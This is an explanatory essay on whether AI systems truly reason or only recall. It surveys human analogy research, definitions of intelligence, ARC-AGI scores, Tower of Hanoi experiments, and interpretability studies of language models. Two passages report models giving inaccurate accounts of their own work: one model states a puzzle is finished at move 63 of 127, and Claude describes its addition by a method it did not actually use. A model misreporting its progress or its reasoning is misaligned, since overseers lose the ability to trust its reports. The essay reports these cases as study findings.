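In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also damage the healthy tissue it passed through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had already read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined to explode under a large force, so he split his army into small groups that arrived together along different roads. When the researchers presented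 the story as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people (20%) solved the tumour problem, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy unprompted. In another experiment without hints, 35–43% succeeded. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% gave a complete or partial solution in another.

Even with a hint, people sometimes fail to apply a method they have learned to a new problem. In 1991 Laura Novick and Holyoak taught students to use the least common multiple of several numbers to work out how many plants to buy for a garden bed. They then gave the students problems with the same structure about marching bands and packets of cookies. For instance, a band that has one member left over whether it marches in rows of 3, 4 or 5 could have 61 members, one more than the least common multiple of those numbers. Only 50–68%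 of the students transferred the method, even when the researchers told them exactly which numbers corresponded.

These results support Kilov's point that people often fail to notice a useful analogy. They support him less on whether people can use one. A few words of advice raised success from a minority to all or most of the participants, which is close to the quick learning from instruction that Krakauer and colleagues describe. The 20% figure is also uncertain, since with 15 people the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 4% to 48%.

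Kilov's evidence about experts is more varied:

- **Chess.** Experts remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but Chase and Simon found in 1973 that most of this advantage disappears when the pieces stand at random. In another study, experts who had used the same trick in four puzzles tried it again in a fifth and missed a better solution, which weaker players found.
- **Surgery.** Neither years of practice nor the number of keyhole operations performed predicted how well surgeons did on a virtual-reality simulator. Only earlier practice on that simulator did.
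- **Medical images.** Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.
- **Changed rules.** When researchers altered the rules of bridge arbitrarily, the better players found it harder to adapt. Expert accountants likewise had more trouble than novices in applying a tax law that replaced an old one.

This is good evidence that much expert skill consists of specialised patterns, but it does not show that the experts lack anything more general. Most of the studies measured how well people did at first on an unfamiliar task, whereas Chollet's measure depends on how much practice they would need to become good at it. A surgeon who does badly on a simulator today might master it in an afternoon. The bridge study comes closer to testing this, but a player who stumbles over new rules may still learn them far faster than someone who has never played cards. Chollet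 can also accept that a grandmaster's skill is a store of patterns, because he locates intelligence in how the grandmaster acquired them.

Another of Kilov's examples partly undermines his argument. In 1998 Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, this time with both players using computers. Kasparov attributed the draw to the machines cancelling his advantage in calculating tactics. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's dominance had rested on recognising patterns and calculating quickly. But calculating the consequences of a move in a new position is much closer to thinking in the ordinary sense than retrieving a stored pattern is.

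Kilov makes a similar argument about scientific discovery, citing research suggesting that each of a scientist's works has about the same chance of success, so the most productive scientists have more successes. People who seem to have a gift for unifying ideas might just be lucky, like those who get at least 15 heads in 20 coin tosses. He estimates that about ten people in ten thousand would do so, but the correct figure is about 207, which if anything helps his case. However, even if every work in a scientist's career has the same chance of success, that chance could be much higher for some scientists than for others.

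Kilov accepts that the inverse square law and similar unifications are real cases of doing more with less, but says they are rare. He concludes from this that if brittle and specialised expertise counts as intelligence in people, a machine made of millions of specialised modules, which he calls an "archipelago of experts", should count as generally intelligent too, even if no idea unites the modules.

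The argument from consistency doesn't explain how new islands of skill appear. A neurologist who reads heart scans badly can retrain as a cardiologist, and before medical school she knew neither subject. If the archipelago has no module for a problem, either someone must build one or it must build one itself. If it can build its own, it has the learning ability Chollet was trying to measure. Kilov has shown that stored patterns make up more of human intelligence than Krakauer and colleagues allow, but not that they make up all of it.

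### LeCun's adaptable specialists

LeCun wants researchers to aim directly at quick learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which he co-wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and others, proposes that the field drop artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its goal and pursue superhuman adaptable intelligence instead. A system with this kind of intelligence could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. The paper measures this intelligence by how fast the system learns new tasks.

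Goldfeder and colleagues deny that even humans have general intelligence. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who is good only by human standards, since programmers can now easily write software that plays far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains have little of all three, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think the same limits favour specialised machines, and that an AI that predicts protein structures shouldn't also fold laundry.

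Like Kilov, they accept a collection of specialists, but they require that it can learn new specialities. The weak point is that "speed" is ambiguous. A machine that plays ten million games overnight learns faster by the clock than a person who needs a month and a few hundred games, but it learns far less efficiently in Chollet's sense. They mention both speed and efficiency under realistic limits on resources, and they leave open which tasks count as useful. A critic who complains that language models learn slowly needs to say whether the complaint is about time or efficiency.

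### Intelligence as success

Bostrom's argument treats intelligence as success in reaching goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, express the same idea as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment whose description is one bit longer counts half as much. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is bounded.

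Breadth matters a great deal on this definition. Legg and Hutter compare the chess computer Deep Blue with a very simple agent that records how much reward each action has brought, usually picks the best one and occasionally tries another at random. The simple agent scores higher because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial regularities outside chess.

For Legg and Hutter, knowledge matters only if an agent can use it. A psychologist wrote in 1921 that intelligence was the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed, and Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They answer that an agent may need to know many things to do well, but must also be able to use them effectively for some purpose. It doesn't matter to them whether the agent's internal workings look intelligent.

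They did not set out to measure how efficiently an agent learns, but this affects its score. In one of their environments, an agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did before, and the reward halves at every step. An agent that takes ten steps to discover this, earning nothing until then, has only about a thousandth of the reward left to collect. But the score does not penalize knowledge the agent brings with it. If its makers built in the rule, or trained it for ten million rounds beforehand, it collects almost everything and gets full credit, whereas Chollet would count that knowledge against it.

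Goldfeder and colleagues object that nothing with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats the others on average across all possible problems. But the theorem gives every problem equal weight, while Legg and Hutter give simple environments much more weight than complicated ones. Their definition is also a scale, so one agent can score higher than another even if no real agent could reach the top. The better objection is that no one can calculate *K*, so a real test can only sample some environments and estimate the rest.

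Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's suit different purposes. Someone choosing which system to train for an unforeseen job would want to know how efficiently each learns. A trained system's customers and opponents mostly need to know what it can already do and how quickly it will adjust while they are dealing with it. Bostrom's argument is about what a system can do, so a low score on Chollet's measure doesn't refute it.

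### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

A single score doesn't show whether a system succeeds through knowledge or through reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores ten abilities separately, each out of 10 points. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which developed from Cattell's division between fluid and crystallised intelligence. The totals for two OpenAI models, and the scores most relevant to the difference between knowing and thinking, were as follows.

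| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| All ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 is close to what the critics describe, with plenty of knowledge and almost no reasoning on unfamiliar problems. GPT-5 doesn't fit that description, because its gains weren't only in facts. Its total is 30 points higher, and only one of those points came from knowledge, while seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics. The scores can't measure how many more facts GPT-5 knows, since GPT-4 was already within two points of the maximum for knowledge and the test covers only what educated people know.

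The remaining gaps are mostly in the kinds of learning that Chollet's view of intelligence emphasizes. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia. Within reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction but only half for induction, which means discovering the rule behind some examples. It scored zero for adaptation, tested with a card-sorting game in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

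Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to make up for a weakness. A model that can't store new memories can be given a very long context, and a model that misremembers facts can be connected to a search engine. The researchers think the long context is expensive and fails for tasks that build on weeks of experience.

How much these gaps matter depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still earn nine points for speed. Reynolds thinks such a system lacks something essential to general intelligence, so one ability shouldn't make up for the lack of the other. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They call the equal weights one choice among many and recommend reporting the full profile of scores as well as the total.

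### What the ARC-AGI scores show

Chollet published a set of puzzles with his definition, and ARC Prize has since released harder versions under the name ARC-AGI. In a typical puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids show a pattern before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions that people seem to have from early life, such as that of an object. They are meant to keep the formula's *P* and *E* small and *D* large, so that a high score would have to come from efficient learning.

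The leading score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The third version puts the solver in small interactive environments without explaining the rules or the goal, and scores it partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all the environments, while the best AI score at release in March 2026 was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

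ARC Prize keeps the test environments private, so stored answers can't easily explain such scores. The scores count strongly against the claim that these systems can only repeat solutions from their training. Anyone who cited the 0.50% in March as a sign of what such systems could never do would have had to withdraw that claim within months.

It is harder to say whether the systems became more efficient learners, because the scores measure skill, and much of the denominator in Chollet's formula is unknown. Scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7%, a factor of about 125. If everything else in the formula had stayed the same, intelligence would have risen by the same factor. But if developers had given the newer model 125 times as much relevant practice, intelligence as the formula defines it would not have risen at all. Even when the test environments are secret, a developer can make thousands of similar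 ones for training, which would raise *E* and lower *D*. Counting actions measures how efficiently a system learns during the test, but not how efficiently it learned beforehand.

A system may solve a puzzle by finding the rule at once or by generating and checking a great many guesses, and its score will be the same either way. On the original ARC-AGI-1, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is too little to pay for an enormous search on each puzzle, but it doesn't include the cost of training.

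The software around the model can also change the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the program that passes information between the model and the test, and 99.9% on the same benchmark that day with another. Theــ second harness used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues might see the extra 37 points as a contortion, in which good context management makes up for a missing long-term memory. On Legg and Hutter's definition, the model and its software together form one agent, and the whole 99.9% counts as that agent's score. On Chollet's definition, the denominator includes any knowledge of such tasks that OpenAI's engineers built into those features, along with everything the model had learned before the test.

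## What do experiments show about recall and reasoning in language models?

ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles secret so that systems can't repeat stored answers, but most questions people ask language models resemble ones already on the internet. Researchers test whether a model recalls an answer or works it out by changing a familiar problem so that the old answer no longer helps. If the model's score falls much further than a person's would, the model was probably relying on memory.

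The comparison with people matters because the changed problem may be harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) give an example from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has new problems every year. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was slightly easier, but language models scored lower. The researchers suspect that the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data. Each exam has only 15 questions, so luck could explain part of the difference.

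In an earlier test, in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, then reversed the question and asked it to name the parents' celebrity child. It got 79% of the parents right but only 33% of the children. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. When the team trained other models on invented facts of the form "A is B", the models could not supply A when given B. They called this failure the reversal curse.

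The reversal curse is a failure of memory rather than reasoning. If the prompt includes the sentence about Cruise's mother, a model easily answers the question about her son. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues largely removed the effect by also training models on text in reverse order. People have a milder version. Most of us find it easier to name the letter after Q than the letter before it, but someone who has just learned who composed a piece of music can usually also name a piece by that composer.

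### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems they could make harder without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles and wrote simulators to check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
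| River Crossing | Take *N* actors and their *N* agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Depends on *N* and the boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* stacked blocks into a given pattern | Roughly proportional to *N* |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write out long reasoning before they answer with similar models that don't. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

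On small puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, written reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of every model fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

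Shojaee and colleagues then put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping. The models resembled Ryle's weak chess player, who can recite every maxim but still plays badly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, even though that takes only 11. It went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models had less to draw on. This is plausible for large numbers of pairs, but three pairs and a boat for two is a classic puzzle from the early Middle Ages, so a model that relied on memory should have done well on it.

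### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Alex Lawsen published a reply the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because no solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models as failing these puzzles, but have since removed them. They also note that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, so the mistake does not explain the whole collapse.

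Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room, or stopped because they expected to. At about 10 tokens per move, a complete solution for *N* disks takes

10 × (2^*N* − 1) tokens,

so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The models failed much earlier than this. Eight disks need only 2,550 tokens, about 4% of the limit. Lawsen accepts this but thinks that the models misjudge how much room they have. One broke off a solution with the explanation that it wanted "to avoid making this too long".

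However, stopping early cannot explain illegal moves. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 out of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of tests designed so that memorised answers are of little use, describes a similar failure by a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the seven-disk puzzle. Its moves were correct up to move 22. Then it placed a disk on a smaller one and continued with invalid moves. At move 63 its output stated that the puzzle was finished, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

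Another possible explanation is that even a reliable process makes occasional slips, and a long solution gives it more chances to do so. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets *T* tokens right with probability *p*^*T*. For *p* = 0.9999 and *T* = 10,000, this is only 37%. But slips at a constant rate would produce a gentler decline than Shojaee and colleagues found. A model that solved 95% of five-disk puzzles would solve

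0.95^(255/31) ≈ 66%

of eight-disk ones. R1 solved 18%, and nearly all the eight-disk solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried out in its reasoning were wrong. The models must therefore have made mistakes more often per move as the puzzles grew. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the largest puzzle such a model can learn depends on more than how fast solutions lengthen. It also matters how many moves there are to choose from, and whether each move depends on only a small part of the puzzle.

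When Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, several models wrote short ones that correctly solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He ran only a few trials. He concludes that the models understand the solution and merely fail to type it out. But this program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have recalled it. To test for understanding, Lawsen would need to ask for a program that solves a puzzle with unfamiliar rules. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point about a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the student can get them. Someone who only cares what a system can achieve has less reason to object to the software.

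Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to separate these explanations with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few moves at a time and told it the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of its output can't have been the only problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

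The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. A simple rule solves this version, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, with nobody separated from their agent. This takes 2*N* − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. Gemini had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the version in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, so that failure was not common to all such models.

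These experiments mainly test reasoning, particularly the ability to carry out a long procedure accurately. People are bad at this too. Few of us could write out the 255 moves for an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if we couldn't see the disks. It is much easier with a real tower. You move the smallest disk on every other move, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between only one legal move leaves that disk in place. The pegs show the current position, so you don't have to remember it. A fair comparison would therefore give the person and the model the same aids.

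All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. ARC-AGI scores rose so much in 2026 alone that a failure at eight disks in 2025 is weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model that can solve a puzzle by reasoning from given rules might still be unable to discover the rules behind what it observes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found geometric patterns that let astronomers predict where the planets would be. Newton's law of gravity later explained those patterns and applied to much else. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned something like Newton's law.

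Researchers simulated solar systems and turned each into a list of the planets' positions over time. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million weights and trained on 10 million lists. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

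Next they trained the model a little further, this time to give the force on a planet. According to Newton, this is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. A model that already kept track of masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn this. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the forces in our own solar system, and its estimates of the rest were poor.

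They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best matched its answers. On five different samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas. One of them was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)),

which leaves out distance altogether. For comparison, they gave another model the true masses and positions, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

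The test was slightly unfair to the first model. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a list of positions contains almost no information about that mass. Newton could not have worked out the exact force from those positions either. But he would have known how the force changes with distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

The experiment shows that almost perfect prediction is possible without understanding. Kepler, too, predicted the planets' positions very well without knowing the law of gravity, which nobody discovered until most of a century later.

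Critics of language models can draw only a limited conclusion from this. The orbit model was trained only on positions, while a language model's training text includes Newton's law many times, along with explanations and worked examples. The failure also doesn't apply to every network. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which Pablo Lemos and others recovered the law of gravity from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

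### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, including two who worked on the orbit study, tested whether models can use concepts they define correctly. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time.

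When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify possible examples of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, or edit one. The models failed at producing and editing about 40% of the time. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the possible examples, while guessing would have got half wrong. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. But when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. Asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

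Mancoridis and colleagues criticise the use of exams to test models. A few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in predictable ways, so someone who answers those questions correctly can normally answer others on the subject. If models misunderstand things in other ways, we learn much less from their good scores. This is a strong objection to comparing models with people by their exam results.

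The study gives critics their best evidence that a model can have knowledge without understanding. But the models usually applied the concepts correctly, so the study is evidence of patchy understanding rather than none. Mathematics teachers often see the same failure in students, who can state a definition and then misapply it. Some of the models' mistakes may also have special causes. For example, models receive tokens rather than sounds, which makes rhyme harder for them than for people who can hear.

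Chacón Sartori had language models improve computer programs and adjust the settings used to train other models, and compared how often their changes worked with how often their explanations were right. In the task where the model could observe little of what determined the result, its changes worked more often than its explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the task where it could observe more, its explanations were right more often than its changes worked, by 30 points. The tasks therefore differ by 61 points (95% confidence interval 33 to 91), but two tasks are too few to show that observability is the cause. People can also do something well but explain it incorrectly. For example, many good cyclists would give a wrong account of how they stay upright.

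### Tracing a two-step inference

In all these experiments, researchers infer what happens inside a model from its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the model's internal activity directly, then alter it to see how the output changes.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have stored a direct association between Dallas, capital and Austin, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas, a word not in the prompt, and this activity contributed to the answer. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

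The second result matters more because it shows that the model uses the state to find the capital. The experiment in which a classifier separated true statements from false ones did not include this check. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was combining a remembered association with a short inference.

In this example the model does a little of what thinking involves, because it combines two stored facts to reach an answer. It does so without writing down any steps. Combining two facts is a small step that people take without noticing. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, cites a January 2026 report by Ryan Greenblatt that more recent models can link three facts in this way.

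Tracing also shows that a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses several processes at once. One estimates the rough size of the answer, about 92, and another works out that the last digit must be 5. Together they give 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The calculation is still real, but both critics and defenders should be careful about using a model's explanations as evidence. People, too, often give plausible but mistaken reasons for what they have done.

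### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these to argue that models can have three kinds of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections, and ask what a model's internal workings connect.

**Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways the same thing can appear. Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to text about it in other languages and to pictures of it. Such a pattern, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's possible activity. This feature also affected the model's output. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about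 its physical form, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

A sceptic can accept all this and still say the model merely groups similar inputs. Beckmann and Queloz would reply that grouping a thing's appearances is a large part of having a concept of it. They claim only that features work like human concepts in this respect, not that the model has any experience of bridges.

**State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and keeps track of how things change. The main evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which a single move can turn over many discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to suggest legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training. They then trained a separate program to read the board position from the model's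 internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

Li and colleagues also changed that activity so that it represented a black disc as white. The model then suggested moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Its suggestions were therefore based on a representation of the board, not just on which moves tend to follow which.

Vafa and colleagues' results limit what we can conclude from this. They also trained models on Othello games, then taught them new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position. A model that relied on its representation of the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position, and differently if they don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for treating matching positions alike and 0.62 for treating different positions differently. A network with no earlier training on Othello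 games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same legal moves.

The two findings are compatible. Training a model to predict legal moves rewards it for representing whatever determines which moves are legal, and it need not represent anything else accurately. The model can predict which moves would be legal if the board were changed, but it makes little use of the board for other purposes. Its understanding is real but narrower than that of a human player, who can normally tell both whether a move is legal and who has more discs.

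**Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers "modulo 113", which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The researchers trained the network on only some of them and never gave it the rule.

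It first memorised the sums it had seen, and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It represents a number *a* by an angle, 2π*a*/113, and combines the angles of two numbers with formulas from school trigonometry such as

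cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

It then compares the total rotation with every possible answer *c*. For a given frequency *k*, the score of *c* is in effect

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which has its maximum value of 1 when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer 13. At a frequency of 50, though, 14 would score −0.94. High frequencies have the opposite weakness, because they give high scores to some answers that are far from the correct one. The network adds the scores for five frequencies, and only the correct answer does well on all of them.

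Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by switching off parts of the network at different points in its training. They found that the general method had begun to form while the network was still answering from memory. Training penalised large weights, which discouraged storing every sum separately, and over time the network discarded what it had memorised.

This is the clearest case of a network moving from recall to a method, and it contradicts the idea that a system that starts by storing facts can only store more of them. Children make a similar change when they stop reciting sums and learn to add. But the network was tiny, did only one task, and needed the penalty on large weights to make the change. Large language models also seem to use several frequencies when they add ordinary numbers. They combine these with other methods, as in Claude's answer to 36 + 59.

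Beckmann and Queloz add a qualification. The network learned its rule for addition during training, and its weights have been fixed since then, so its grasp of addition is what psychologists call crystallised intelligence. Finding a new principle while working on a problem would take fluid intelligence, and they treat the ARC-AGI puzzles as the main test of it. They considered models weak at these puzzles, which was fair for the models they discussed, but the best models are no longer weak at them.

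### Separating memory from reasoning

If a model contains both stored facts and general methods, it might be possible to remove one and leave the other. Jack Merullo and colleagues tried this in 2025. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, Merullo's team measured how much a model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. Suppose changing one weight adds 0.01 to the error on each of 1,000 texts, while changing another adds 1 to the error on a single text and nothing to the rest. The average error rises by 0.01 in the first case and by only 0.001 in the second. Weights like the first are part of something the model uses all the time, and weights like the second are more likely to store particular passages.

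When Merullo and colleagues removed the components that made little difference to the average, the model became much worse at reciting passages from its training text and worse at answering factual questions from memory. It could still answer questions when given the relevant text, and its logical reasoning was largely intact. Its arithmetic also got worse, which suggests that this model did arithmetic partly with narrow, specialised methods.

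This result is the most direct evidence against the claim that language models only store and retrieve. If logical reasoning only retrieved stored passages, it should have declined as much as recitation did. People with amnesia can similarly lose much of their memory and still reason well. However, the experiment does not show how good the remaining reasoning is. The weights that a model uses for many texts include those for grammar and common phrases, and some of the reasoning that survived may depend on shallow patterns that are widely useful.

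Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised text and crude shortcuts to general principles. Several mechanisms usually work on the same problem at once, and a poor one can outweigh a good one. They cite studies of syllogisms such as "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits". Researchers found a part of the model that handles the logical form correctly, whatever the argument is about. Yet the model was less likely to accept an equally valid argument with absurd premises, because other mechanisms responded to the content.

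People make the same mistake. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people often accept invalid arguments if they find the conclusion believable, and are more likely to reject valid ones if they don't. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from language models in that they can notice a misleading shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. The two see only scattered signs of this in language models, such as features that track how confident the model is in an answer. Evans's subjects had this ability, but many didn't use it, even though he had told them to judge only the logic.

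## Can a system built on existing knowledge discover anything new?

Nearly all the problems in those experiments had known answers, so a model's training text might have contained something close to them. Nobody has written down the answer to an unsolved problem, so if language models only store and retrieve what people have written, they should never solve one.

For several years, AI models discovered nothing new. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this as a challenge to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* on 8 August 2023, though he may have raised it elsewhere before. Patel said that the models had memorised almost everything people know, yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause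 the same symptom and that this points to a cure. If a model can think, its failure to discover anything is more surprising the more it has memorised.

### Replies to Patel

Amodei agreed that AI models had made no big discoveries. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the models knew more facts than people and could be creative in ordinary ways, such as writing a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy. He suspected that discovery also takes more skill than the models had. He expected them to be suited to biology, because a biologist needs to know many facts, while a physicist has to think up a formula. But he admitted he had no real answer for why their extra knowledge didn't already give them an advantage.

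The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), he wrote that this was now less clear, and relayed Dwarkesh Patel's report that nobody had given Patel a good answer to his question.

Another reply is that people miss connections too. Breeders selected animals for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace saw that nature could do the same. Don Swanson, an information scientist, found a connection very like the one in Patel's example. In 1986 he was reading about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Some papers reported that patients' blood was unusually thick, and others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson was the first to suggest in print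 that fish oil might help. A small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

This explains why people miss connections better than it explains why models do. Few doctors had read both sets of papers, whereas a model's training text may well contain both. The reply needs a further step, which is that having two facts is different from comparing them. A system with *n* facts has

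*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs to compare. For ten million facts this is about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, which would take 1.6 million years at one pair per second. Nothing in pretraining requires a model to compare a passage about fish oil with a passage about cold fingers, since it only has to predict the next token of each. Once trained, it computes nothing until someone gives it a prompt. A researcher with a problem on her mind compares it with whatever she happens to read.

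If this is right, models should begin to make discoveries when developers train them to search for solutions, give them a definite question and let them work on it for a long time. A critic who thinks models can only repeat stored text should expect no discoveries even under these conditions.
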